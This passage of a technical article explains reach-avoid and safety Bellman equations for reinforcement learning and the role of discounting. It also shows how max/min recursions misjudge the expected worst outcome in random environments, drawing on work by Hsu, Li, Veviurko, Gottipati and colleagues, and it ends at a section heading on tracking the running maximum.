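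The overlap can also leave out states from which the problem can be solved. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection before cross traffic can see the car. The intersection is the failure set, and the target is the set of positions where the car is visible. A car going too fast to stop will end up in the intersection, so it is outside the safe set, but it solves the problem if it becomes visible first. In another of their examples, a particle rises at constant speed inside a rectangle, and the controller can only push it sideways. The particle always leaves the rectangle eventually, which counts as failure, so the safe set is empty. Yet from many positions it can reach a target box on its way up.

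### The reach-avoid Bellman equation

Let the target margin $l(s)$ be at least 0 inside the target and negative outside it. The score of a trajectory is

$$\max_{\tau\ge 0}\ \min\Big\{\,l(s_\tau),\ \min_{\kappa\le\tau} g(s_\kappa)\Big\}.$$

The agent in effect chooses a time $\tau$ at which scoring stops, so nothing that happens later affects its score. The score is the smaller of the target margin at $\tau$ and the worst safety margin up to $\tau$. It is at least 0 exactly when the trajectory is in the target at $\tau$ and has not failed up to then.

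Let $V(s)$ be the best score the agent can achieve from $s$ in a deterministic environment. If it stops the clock now, it gets $\min\{g(s), l(s)\}$. If it goes on, it gets the current safety margin or the best value among the next states, whichever is smaller. Taking the better of the two options gives

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max\big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

Suppose a robot is two steps from a target whose value is 1. The middle state has a safety margin of 0.5 and a target margin of −1, so its value is $\min\{0.5, \max\{-1, 1\}\} = 0.5$. The starting state, with a safety margin of 2 and a target margin of −2, also has the value 0.5. If the middle state's safety margin were −0.5, both values would be −0.5, and the robot would need another route.

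Like the undiscounted equation for avoidance, this one has too many solutions, but here the wrong ones are too high rather than too low. Suppose a state has a safety margin of 1 and a target margin of −1, and its only action leads back to itself. The agent never reaches the target, so the correct value is −1, but every number from −1 to 1 satisfies the equation. A value of 1 would mean that the agent can still reach the target from the next state, and because the next state is the same state, the equation still holds. The correct value function is the smallest solution, and a larger one can give a positive value to an agent that waits forever without reaching the target.

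Hsu and colleagues remove the wrong solutions with the same random-ending idea that produced the safety Bellman equation. If the episode ends after the current step, the agent gets only what it would have got by stopping the clock:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max\big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$ because neither the maximum with $l(s)$ nor the minimum with $g(s)$ can widen the gap between two estimates. In the waiting loop with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation's only solution is now $V = -1$.

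### Why discounting is cautious here

Ending early can hide later failures, which is why the discounted equation for avoidance accepts some states from which failure is inevitable. In reach-avoid problems, ending early counts against an agent that has not yet reached the goal. The agent can always choose to stop now, so the value of stopping, $\min\{l, g\}$, never exceeds the true value, and averaging it in can only lower the result. Any state with a discounted value of at least 0 is therefore in the reach-avoid set.

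However, the equation also rejects states from which the target can be reached safely but is many steps away. Suppose the safety margin is 1 everywhere, and the target margin is 1 in the target and −1 elsewhere. The value $k$ steps from the target is then $2\gamma^k - 1$, the negative of the value in the chain that leads to a failure. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.06 six steps away and −0.04 seven steps away, so the equation rejects every state seven or more steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ it accepts states up to 6,931 steps away. Hsu and colleagues prove that the accepted set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises and, under mild technical conditions, approaches the true reach-avoid set.

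Discounting also stops the agent from putting off its arrival. Without it, waiting one step can have the same value as moving one step closer, so an agent that picks the highest value may wait forever. Discounting makes the first term of the equation negative everywhere outside the target. A state outside the target can then have a value of at least 0 only if its safety margin is positive and the best next state has a strictly higher value. An agent that follows the exact solution from such a state keeps moving to states with higher values. If there are finitely many states, it can't do this forever, so it reaches the target.

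### Convergence and experiments

The Q-learning version moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation, with $\max_b Q(s',b)$ in place of $\max_a V(s')$. Hsu and colleagues prove that it converges with probability 1 for finite sets of states and actions, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. The theorem assumes a transition function that gives one next state for each state and action. The update printed in the theorem uses the worst next action instead of the best, which must be a mistake, because the equation it refers to and the contraction proof both use the best.

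With a table of 81 by 241 cells for the rising particle, the accepted set stayed inside the true set and grew towards it as $\gamma$ rose. A neural network gave similar results, with some errors near the boundary.

The researchers also trained the particle on an ordinary sum of rewards, with 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for failure. The sum produced a decent reach-avoid set only with a well-chosen penalty. Even then, its trajectories often came close to the obstacles, and fewer of them succeeded than with the reach-avoid objective. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, agents trained on the sum failed from the region below the obstacles, even when training episodes ended at each collision. The reach-avoid agents succeeded from almost everywhere they should have. In the first comparison, the methods also differed in their discount factors, with $\gamma = 0.95$ for the sum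 and 0.9999 for reach-avoid.

For larger problems, Hsu and colleagues compared the network's predictions with simulated runs of the learned policy. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails, and a false failure is the reverse.

| Problem | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
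| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two-car game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The cars drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. Lunar Lander is a standard test in which a spacecraft must touch down in a marked area. In the two-car game, an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it.

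In every row, false successes, the dangerous error, have the higher rate. The exact solution would never count a state as a success if no policy could succeed from it, but as with avoidance, that guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network. Some false successes may also come from states where a good policy exists but training didn't find it.

### Checking a learned policy by simulation

Hsu and colleagues respond by treating the network as an untrusted oracle, whose proposals need checking. They simulate the network's policy instead of relying on its prediction of success. If the simulated run reaches the target without a failure, the state passes the check.

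The same test can replace the sign of the value in a safety filter. Before each action, the filter simulates taking that action and then following the reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run fails, the robot follows the reach-avoid policy instead, which is known to work from the current state because the previous check succeeded. As long as the robot starts in a state that passes the test, it always has a tested way to the target.

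For both cars this cut the false-success rate to zero, as it must if the simulator is accurate. The remaining false failures, at 4.8% and 2.5%, only make the filter stricter than necessary. A poor policy also makes the filter stricter, because fewer states pass the test. One simulated run is enough only because the environment is deterministic. If outcomes were random, a run from a given state could succeed and the next run from the same state could fail.

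The check is similarly weaker when there is an opponent. In the two-car game, the researchers had the attacker follow its learned policy and tried $3^{10}$ (59,049) steering sequences for the defender. In 33% of the sampled states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one of these sequences could stop the attacker. The simulation modeled the cars' motion accurately, but the learned defender was too weak.

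### Discounting without moving the boundary

Random endings make the accepted set too large for avoidance and too small for reach-avoid. Another kind of discounting leaves the boundary where it is. Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so one can multiply the margin at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and take the best result. For the task of reaching a target, with no failures to avoid, this gives

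$$V(s) = \max\Big\{l(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

A state $k$ steps from a target with margin 1 has the value $\gamma^k$, which is positive at any distance.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, derive a Bellman update for the continuous-time version of this problem, using a value function that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2021. The update looks a short time $\sigma$ ahead and checks the margins within that interval, so a brief pass through the target between two decisions still counts. It is a contraction with factor $e^{-\lambda\sigma}$, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate, and its only fixed point gives the exact reachable set. Shortening the interval captures the motion more accurately but brings the factor closer to 1, which slows convergence.

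The method was tested with small neural networks on two problems. In the first, the controller sets the acceleration of a point that must reach a target. The learned values closely matched a numerical solution, but given unlimited time the point can reach the target from anywhere, so the problem doesn't test whether the method can learn the boundary between states where the controller can succeed and states where it can't. The second problem, in which a steered car must avoid a disc, has such a boundary, and the learned boundary matched an undiscounted reference well. The results for both problems are shown in plots, without error figures for the boundary. Training also used a known model of the dynamics. Whether it is guaranteed to converge with a neural network remains an open question.

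*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary sum instead, with the kind of running cost described at the end of the previous section. In the convention used here, the agent receives a positive reward inside the target and exactly 0 outside it. The best discounted sum is then positive if the agent can reach the target and 0 if it can't. For the accelerating point, the learned values differed from a grid solution by 0.02 on average and 0.10 at most.

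Solanki and colleagues also could not extract the reachable set's boundary directly from the computed values, because the value is exactly 0 everywhere outside the set. They had to overlay the classical method's boundary on their own result to compare the two.

Avoidance has the same problem. The corresponding equation is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

which the previous section set aside because its value doesn't show how much room a safe agent has. Its sign is nevertheless correct. If the agent can stay out of the failure set forever, every discounted margin is at least 0, and later ones shrink towards 0, so the value is exactly 0. If failure is unavoidable, the value is negative. For a state $k$ steps from a permanent failure with margin −1, it is $-\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is −0.48 seven steps ahead, where the safety Bellman equation already gives a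 positive value, and −0.005 fifty steps ahead.

An exact solution would therefore classify every state correctly, but even a small error in a network's estimates can cause a misclassification. The value of every permanently safe state is exactly at the threshold, so an estimate of −0.001 is enough to label it unsafe. Lowering the threshold can allow for such errors. Suppose estimates are off by up to 0.01 and the filter accepts anything from −0.01 upwards. It then accepts all safe states, but it is certain to reject doomed states only up to 37 steps before the failure at $\gamma = 0.9$, or 389 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The horizon is finite again, though longer than the 6 and 68 steps of the safety Bellman equation.

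### The same idea for reach-avoid

El-Hajj and colleagues and Solanki and colleagues leave reach-avoid to future work. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, solve it by discounting both margins according to when they occur. In discrete time and without disturbances, their score would give the equation

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max\big\{l(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\big\}\Big\}.$$

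The waiting loop now has value 0, so success has to mean a value strictly above 0. The proof therefore needs strict inequalities in the definitions of the target and the acceptable states. With them, every positive discount rate gives exactly the same reach-avoid set.

The other methods assume deterministic dynamics, except for the opponent in the two-car game. Li and colleagues allow disturbances, such as wind, within known bounds, and count a state as a success only if the controller can cope with the worst disturbance. None of these methods assigns probabilities to outcomes.

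Li and colleagues compute their values on a grid, where the choice of discount rate matters a good deal. In one example, a point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. It must reach the interval from −1 to 1 without leaving the interval from −2 to 2, which is possible from anywhere inside the larger interval. At a discount rate of 100 per second, the exact value at position 1.99 is about $4\times10^{-46}$. The solver gives values near the edge the wrong sign because much larger values of the opposite sign just outside the interval outweigh them.

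Heavy discounting also makes the computation stop too early. A positive value shows that the controller can reach the target, but acting on that value alone may not get it there in finite time. Li and colleagues therefore build the controller from intermediate results, which show what it can achieve within one time step, two time steps and so on. Reaching the target from a point near the edge takes 50 time steps. At a discount rate of 1, the computation ran for 85 steps before the values stopped changing noticeably, but at a rate of 100 it ran for only 6, too few to build the controller.

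The same thing happened with a steered car subject to a disturbance. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the computing time from 76 seconds to 2. The controllers built at rates of 1.5 and 3 reached the target, while those built at 5 and 10 ran out of intermediate results before reaching it. Li and colleagues suggest a rate between one and three times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which bounds how quickly nearby trajectories can separate.

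### Reaching a target and staying there

A reach-avoid solution does not guarantee what happens after the system reaches its target. For example, a drone that flies through its landing zone and then crashes still satisfies the reach-avoid objective. Li and colleagues therefore also address the stabilize-avoid problem, in which the system must reach the target safely, remain safe and settle into a region inside the target.

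Their method has two steps. The first is to find regions inside the target where the controller can hold the system despite the disturbance. This step uses a control Lyapunov-value function, which measures how far the system will stray from a chosen point, with later deviations weighted more heavily. If this measure is finite, the controller can bring the system at an exponential rate into the smallest region where the system can be held. Once the system is in a region where the function is below a given level, the controller can keep it there.

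The second step takes the largest such region that fits inside the target and solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with that region as the new target. The system follows the reach-avoid controller until it arrives, then switches to the stabilising one. It stays safe after the switch as long as the region contains no failures. If the designers know a point in the target where the system can rest, they can use a simpler Lyapunov function for that point, including a learned one.

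The car example shows why the first step has to find a region instead of a point. The car drives at constant speed, so it can't stop at the centre of a circular target. With the reach-avoid controller alone, it repeatedly entered and left the target, whereas with the two-step controller it reached the inner region and then kept circling in a ring inside the target.

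## Why does the method go wrong when the environment is random?

In a random environment, the same action in the same state can have different results. For example, a robot's wheels may grip once and slip the next time. Q-learning with the min/max recursion still converges, but its limit is not the expected worst step. The limit makes the future look safer than it is, so an agent that relies on it can prefer a dangerous action to a safe one.

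### Convergence to a different number

With random transitions, the safety Bellman equation contains an average over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_b Q(s',b)\Big\}.$$

The contraction proof still works, because averaging over next states can't increase the largest difference between two estimates. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and Q-learning converges to it under the usual conditions.

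A convergence proof doesn't establish what the solution measures. In a deterministic environment, we know this from the derivation, which splits the worst margin on a trajectory into the margin now and the worst margin later. In a random environment, that split still holds for every trajectory, but the worst margin later is random, and the equation replaces it with an average.

Replacing a random later cost with its average doesn't change the expected sum of costs, but it can lower the expected maximum. For example, if the current cost is 1 and the later cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the sum is 1 or 3, which averages 2. Adding the average later cost to the current cost also gives 2. The maximum of the two costs is 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, but the maximum of the current cost and the average later cost is only 1.

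A contraction proof that averages over next states, such as the one for *ShieldVLA*, shows that training converges in a random environment, but not that it converges to the expected worst margin.

### Why the error points towards danger

The recursion always errs in the same direction. To see why, fix a policy and suppose that every run ends after a set number of steps, so that we can leave out the discount and work backwards from the end. Let $J(s)$ be the true expected worst cost from state $s$ onwards, and let $W(s)$ be the value that the recursion gives:

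$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max\{c(s),\, W(s')\}\Big].$$

Write $M'$ for the largest cost from the next state $s'$ onwards, so that $J(s')$ is the average of $M'$. In every outcome, $\max\{c(s), M'\}$ is at least $c(s)$, so its average is at least $c(s)$. It is also at least $M'$ in every outcome, so its average is at least $J(s')$. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{c(s), M'\}\,\big|\,s'\big] \;\ge\; \max\{c(s),\, J(s')\}.$$

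At the last step, $W$ and $J$ both equal the cost. One step earlier, the inequality makes $J$ at least as large as $W$, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Hence $W(s) \le J(s)$ for every state $s$, so the recursion never overstates the expected worst cost. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for their robot's costs and conclude that the expected worst cost at a state does not depend only on the expected worst costs of the states that can follow it.

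The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. For any such function, the average of the outputs is at least the output for the average input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with squares. A number that is 0 or 2 with equal probability has an average of 1, whose square is 1, but the average of the squares is 2.

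The two sides of the inequality differ, causing an error, only when the later worst cost has some chance of being higher than the current cost and some chance of being lower. This never happens with yes-or-no costs, because the current cost is always either the lowest or the highest possible value.

For margins, the signs flip, so the recursion can overstate the expected worst margin but never understate it. The discount in the safety Bellman equation errs in the same direction, because it gives too little weight to distant failures. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 removes the discounting error but not the error from randomness.

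In reach-avoid problems, the error can go in either direction because the equation contains both a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the value of the next state is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the equation uses the average, 0. At a state with a target margin of 0 and a large safety margin, the equation gives 0, which is too low, because the true score is 1 or 0 and averages 0.5. At a state with a safety margin of 0 and a very low target margin, the equation again gives 0, which is too high, because the true score is 0 or −1 and averages −0.5. Discounting makes the reach-avoid equation conservative in a deterministic environment, but that may not offset the overestimate in the second case.

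Q-learning has another bias with the same mathematical cause. Its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this highest estimate is too high on average when the estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is then 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. An agent that maximises its margin will therefore also overestimate how safe states are. This bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the others and vanishes as the estimates become exact, whereas the error in the recursion remains even with exact estimates.

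### An example where the agent picks the wrong action

Understating a cost is a problem mainly because it can reverse the ranking of actions, as *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows. The paper is about agents that maximise the largest reward on a trajectory, and its example has two steps. The first step always gives a reward of 6. At the second, the agent chooses between option A, which is equally likely to give 12 or 0, and option B, which is equally likely to give 9 or 7.

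| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward | 12 or 0 | 9 or 7 |
| Average second reward | 6 | 8 |
| Largest reward on the trajectory | 12 or 6 | 9 or 7 |
| True expected largest reward | **9** | 8 |
| Value from the recursion | 6 | **8** |

With option A, the agent has already received a reward of 6, so drawing a 0 next does not lower its maximum, and the true value is 9. The recursion averages the second reward to 6 before comparing it with the 6 already received, so it values option A at only 6. An agent that follows the recursion therefore picks option B and gets 8 on average instead of 9.

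The same numbers also lead to the wrong choice when they are costs. After a cost of 6, the agent should now pick option B, because its expected worst cost is 8 and option A's is 9. But the recursion gives A a lower value than B, 6, so the agent picks A.

The danger is easier to see if we turn the costs into margins. If a cost of up to 10 is tolerable, the margin is 10 minus the cost. The first step then has a margin of 4, option A has −2 or 10, and option B has 1 or 3. Option A fails in half of all runs, while option B never fails. The recursion gives A a value of 4, as if the second step could never lower the worst margin, and gives B a value of 2. The true expected worst margins are 1 for A and 2 for B.

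### The best action depends on the past

Calculating the expected worst cost exactly would correct the choice in this example. Another problem is that the right choice at the second step depends on what happened at the first. The table shows the expected worst cost of each option after different earlier costs.

| Worst cost so far | Option A (12 or 0) | Option B (9 or 7) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
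| 0 | 6 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | equal |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | B |
| 8 | 10 | 8.5 | B |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | equal |

Option A offers an even chance of a zero-cost step but risks a cost of 12. If earlier costs were low, a zero-cost step is valuable because it keeps the worst cost low. After a cost of 6, the worst cost can't fall below 6, so the agent gains much less from a zero-cost step but still risks a cost of 12. Once the worst cost has reached 12, neither option can raise it.

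When the objective is a sum, earlier costs don't affect the choice, because they add the same amount to every option. The rest of a best plan is then itself a best plan from the state it starts in, which control theorists call the principle of optimality. The principle fails on the original states when the objective is the expected worst step. Veviurko and colleagues point out the apparent contradiction in their example, where option A is best for an agent that starts at the first state but option B is best for one that starts at the second.

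No rule that uses only the current state can then be best in general. Suppose the agent reaches the choice with a worst cost so far of 2 in half of its runs and 6 in the other half. If it always picks A, its expected worst cost is the average of 7 and 9, which is 8. Always picking B also gives 8, as does any random mixture of the two that ignores the past. An agent that remembers its worst cost can pick A after 2 and B after 6, which lowers the average to 7.5. The natural fix is therefore to add the worst cost so far to the state, which gives the augmented state.

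### Averaging before or after the minimum

A random environment allows two versions of the recursion, depending on whether the average over next states comes inside or outside the minimum. For a fixed policy and without discounting, they are

$$V_{\text{in}}(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{in}}(s')\big]\Big\}, \qquad V_{\text{out}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min\big\{g(s),\, V_{\text{out}}(s')\big\}\Big].$$

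In a deterministic environment, there is only one next state, so the two versions agree. In a random environment, $V_{\text{in}}$ can be higher than the version with the average outside, but never lower. Neither version can fall below the true expected worst margin, so the version with the average outside is at least as accurate as $V_{\text{in}}$.

Q-learning learns the version with the average outside. Each update uses one next state and takes the minimum of its value and the current margin. The learning rate then averages these minimums over many updates. A neural network trained to minimise squared error also learns this version, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average target. To learn the version with the average inside, an agent would have to average the values of the possible next states before taking the minimum with the current margin. This requires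 either a model of the transition probabilities or a separate estimate of that average.

The outside version handles randomness correctly at the next step but not further ahead. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 and a later margin is 2 or −1 with equal probability. The worst margin is 0.5 or −1, which averages −0.25. This average is the same whether the random margin comes immediately or after the agent passes through a state with a margin of 3.

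| | True value | Average outside | Average inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random margin at the next step | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| A step with margin 3 comes first | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the intermediate state gets the value 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. The agent then compares its current margin with this average, which no longer shows that −1 was possible. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second corrects in this way only for randomness within a fiftieth of a second, and most of the random events that affect its safety happen later.

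### What the recursion does compute

The recursion exactly solves a different problem, in which a gambler watches a run and may collect the cost of one step as a payment. At each step, the gambler must either take the current amount and leave, or give it up for good and continue. The gambler knows the probabilities but can't see the future.

Under a fixed policy, let $W(s)$ be the most the gambler can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Leaving now pays $c(s)$, and going on pays the average of $W(s')$. The gambler takes the better of the two, so

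$$W(s) = \max\Big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[W(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the recursion with the average inside. Q-learning instead learns the version for a gambler who has the slight advantage of seeing the next state before deciding whether to take the current payment.

The expected worst cost is the average amount a second player would collect by waiting until the run is over and then picking the largest cost. Mathematicians call this player a prophet, because picking the right moment during the run would require knowing the future. With option A in the example above, the gambler sees a 6 and must choose between keeping it and trading it for an equal chance of 12 or 0. Either choice gives an average of 6. The prophet collects 12 if it comes and 6 otherwise, for an average of 9.

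A safety engineer needs the prophet's number because the damage from a crash depends on the worst moment in the run, whether or not anyone could have recognised it as the worst when it happened.

The prophet inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, limits the difference when the costs are nonnegative and independent. If the gambler knows their distributions, the best strategy collects at least half as much as the prophet on average, so the recursion understates the expected worst cost by at most a factor of two.

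The proof uses a simple strategy for the gambler. Let $T$ be half of the prophet's expected payment, and let the gambler take the first cost that is at least $T$. Call the probability that such a cost appears $p$, and let $E$ be the sum, over all steps, of the expected amount by which that step's cost exceeds $T$, counting zero when it doesn't. The gambler collects $T$ with probability $p$, plus any excess. The gambler also reaches each step with probability at least $1-p$, and by independence this doesn't affect the cost found there. So the gambler expects at least

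$$pT + (1-p)E.$$

The prophet's reward is never more than $T$ plus the sum of all the excesses. Its average is $2T$, so $2T \le T + E$, and therefore $E \ge T$. The gambler's expected reward is then at least $pT + (1-p)T = T$, which is half of the prophet's average.

A run with a cost of 1, then a step without cost, and then a cost of 100 with probability 1% nearly reaches the factor of two. The gambler can take 1 now or wait for a cost that averages 1, so the recursion gives 1. The true expected worst cost is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$.

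Costs in a control problem are rarely independent, because they depend on the state, and each state depends on the one before it. A car that is going too fast now will probably still be going too fast a tenth of a second later. Without independence, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a run starts with a cost of 1. In each round, a step with zero cost is followed by a step where the last non-zero cost either doubles or drops to 0 permanently, with equal probability.

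For the gambler, this is a fair game. Someone who sees a cost of 4 can take it or wait for 8 or 0, which also averages 4. Waiting never helps on average, so the recursion gives 1 however many rounds there are. The true expected worst cost keeps growing. In half of all runs the largest cost is 1, in a quarter it is 2, and in an eighth it is 4, so each of these cases contributes 1/2 to the average. After $n$ rounds, these contributions add up to $n/2$. The runs that never drop have a probability of $2^{-n}$ and a largest cost of $2^n$, so they contribute another 1:

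$$J = 1 + \frac{n}{2}, \qquad W = 1.$$

After 20 rounds, the true value is 11 times the recursion's value. If every step had a cost, the random change would always come at the next step, and the version with the average outside would give the correct answer.

The gambler's value does still limit the probability of a bad outcome when costs are never negative. One possible strategy is to wait for the first cost of at least $b$, which pays at least $b$ whenever such a cost appears. The best strategy can't do worse, so

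$$\Pr(M \ge b) \le \frac{W}{b}.$$

For option A, where $W$ is 6, the bound says that a cost of 12 or more has a probability of at most one half, which is exactly right. If no cost can exceed some ceiling $B$, adding up this bound over all thresholds also limits the expected worst cost:

$$J \le W\Big(1 + \ln\frac{B}{W}\Big).$$

With ten rounds of doubling, the ceiling is 1,024, the bound is about 7.9, and the true value is 6. The understatement is therefore limited when the range of costs is narrow, but a designer who assigns a very large cost to a catastrophe widens the range.

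### A positive average does not mean that a state is safe

The sign of the expected worst margin does not show whether a state is safe, even if an agent learns that expectation exactly. If the worst margin is +1 or −0.5 with equal probability, the average is 0.25, but half of all runs fail.

In a deterministic environment, the exact undiscounted value is the margin of a single trajectory, so a value of at least 0 guarantees safety. In a random environment, a large margin in some runs can offset failures in others. For example, if one run in 100 has a margin of 10 and the other 99 have a margin of −0.1, the average is 0.001, which is positive even though 99% of runs fail. A budget on expected total cost has the same weakness.

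A negative value also proves less in a random environment than in a deterministic one, where it proves that failure is unavoidable. If the worst margin is 0.1 in 99 runs out of 100 and −100 in the remaining one, the average is about −0.9, although failure is rare. The recursion never understates the expected worst margin, so a negative value still proves that every policy carries some chance of failure from that state, but it doesn't show how large the chance is.

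This affects the safety filter, which lets a robot take any action whose value is positive. The filter would accept an action that leads to failure half the time if its value were 0.25. A robot that took such an action ten times, with independent outcomes, would have about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding failure. An error in the recursion makes this worse. In the margin version of the earlier example, option A has a value of 4, so the filter would accept it even if an engineer had raised the threshold to 3 as a precaution.

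### How the mistake entered the literature

Quah and Quek proposed a Q-learning rule for the largest reward on a trajectory in 2006. They defined the Q-value as the expected largest discounted reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r_0,\ \gamma r_1,\ \gamma^2 r_2, \dots\}\big].$$

To obtain a Bellman equation, they then rewrote it as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\Big[\max\Big\{r_0,\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r_1, \gamma r_2, \dots\}\,\big|\,s',a'\big]\Big\}\Big].$$

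The second line moves an expectation inside a maximum, so in general the two lines are not equal. The inner expectation is $Q(s',a')$, and substituting it gives a recursion that looks just like an ordinary Bellman equation.

The same step appears in the 9 October 2020 version of *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020), which applies the idea to drug design. In a corrected version, Gottipati and colleagues attribute the derivation to Quah and Quek and refute it with a counterexample. In this counterexample, which is one round of the doubling example above, the rewards are 1, then 0, then either 2 or 0 with equal probability. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the expected largest reward is 1.5, but the recursion gives 1.

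The corrected version keeps the recursion but redefines the Q-value as the result of the nested calculation, in which each maximum compares the current reward with an average of later maxima. The Bellman equation then holds by definition, and the proofs that the updates converge and that the greedy policy is optimal apply to this new quantity. But the abstract still describes the goal as maximising the expected maximum reward, which differs from the result of the nested calculation in a random environment.

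Gottipati and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover chemical reactions with several possible products. For these reactions, as in the gambler example, the nested value would be the quality of the molecule a chemist could expect to end up with if they had to accept each molecule on the spot or lose it. But a chemist who keeps a record can go back to the best molecule of the whole run, so the expected maximum is more useful.

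The paper's algorithm also doesn't match its proof. The operators in the contraction proof have the average inside the maximum, but the learning rule uses one sampled next state at a time, so it learns the version with the average outside. The same proof works for both versions, so both converge, but in a random environment they converge to different values.

This problem doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because the drug-design environment and the policy are both deterministic. The agent builds a molecule through a series of simulated reactions, and its score is that of the best molecule it makes. Gottipati and colleagues changed an existing method to use the maximum, then compared the best reward each version found over 400,000 training steps. On three measures of predicted activity against HIV targets, the best reward rose from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20.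 On a general measure of drug-likeness, the two methods tied at 0.948. The gains are small, and the best discount factor differed for each reward.

Veviurko and colleagues trace this history and note that the safety and reach-avoid equations of Fisac, Hsu and their colleagues have the same limitation. The papers that introduced those equations made no comparable mistake, because they assumed deterministic dynamics. The limitation matters when someone uses the equations on a system with random outcomes.

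### Randomness in deterministic worlds

A deterministic environment can still look random to the agent. One reason is that most agents sometimes take random actions to explore. Q-learning is partly protected from this because its target uses the best next action instead of the one the agent actually takes, so in a deterministic environment exploration doesn't change the values it converges to.

The limit then describes an agent that has stopped exploring. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a random action takes it over the edge. Q-learning can correctly rate the ledge as safe for a robot that always takes the best action. But over 100 steps, the exploring robot has a 63% chance of falling.

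Other methods train a critic to predict the results of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions. The recursion then averages over those actions in the same way it would average over random next states, which causes the same error unless the policy is deterministic as well as the environment.

Random errors in carrying out an action affect every method similarly, including Q-learning. If the agent records the action it intended but the motors do something else, the same recorded action leads to different results. Veviurko and colleagues tested this with a ball that the agent steers through a maze by accelerating it in two directions. With a set probability, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and only every third cell on the way gave a smaller reward.

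They compared two versions of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, that both maximise the largest reward. One used the recursion of Gottipati and colleagues, and the other also stored the best reward so far. The version with memory learned to reach the goal, while the other was "highly inconsistent". This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used one maze and counted how often the ball reached the goal, so it didn't measure how far the learned values were from the true ones. The main comparison on mazes without random actions also left out the version without memory, so it is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency came from the randomness.

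Hidden information can also make an environment appear random. Gottipati and colleagues also tested their method on a 3 by 12 grid with gold mines. Each mine gives a positive reward only once, and any later visit gives −1. The agent sees its position but not which mines it has already emptied, so the same move into the same cell can give a reward of 9 one time and −1 another. The rules involve no chance, but a table with one entry per position has to average over these results.

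In this grid, the hidden information did little harm, because the best routes never visit a mine twice. In all ten runs, the agent that maximised the largest reward learned to take the top row, which contains the mine worth 9 and has a total reward of 26.8. Ordinary Q-learning took the bottom row, which has a higher total of 27.5 but no mine worth more than 6.

For a safety critic, hidden information can matter much more. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a corner with a margin of 0.5, and then crosses an open stretch with a margin of 3. If the floor at the corner is dry, the robot gets round with a margin of 2. If it is wet, the robot slides into the wall and the margin is −1. The floor is wet on half of all trips, but the camera can't detect the water. These are the numbers from the second row of the table on averaging, so Q-learning gives the approach a value of 0.5, although the robot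 hits the wall on half of its trips. With a sensor that detects water, the environment is deterministic again, and the approach has a value of 0.5 on a dry floor and −1 on a wet one.

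## Does remembering the worst step so far repair the method?

Adding the running maximum to the state repairs the method. Each step's cost can then be redefined as the amount by which it raises the running maximum. Over a run, these increases add up to the largest original cost, so the objective is an ordinary sum again, and Q-learning converges to the true expected worst cost even in a random environment. However, the agent has more states to learn about and gets useful feedback at fewer steps.

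### Paying only for new records

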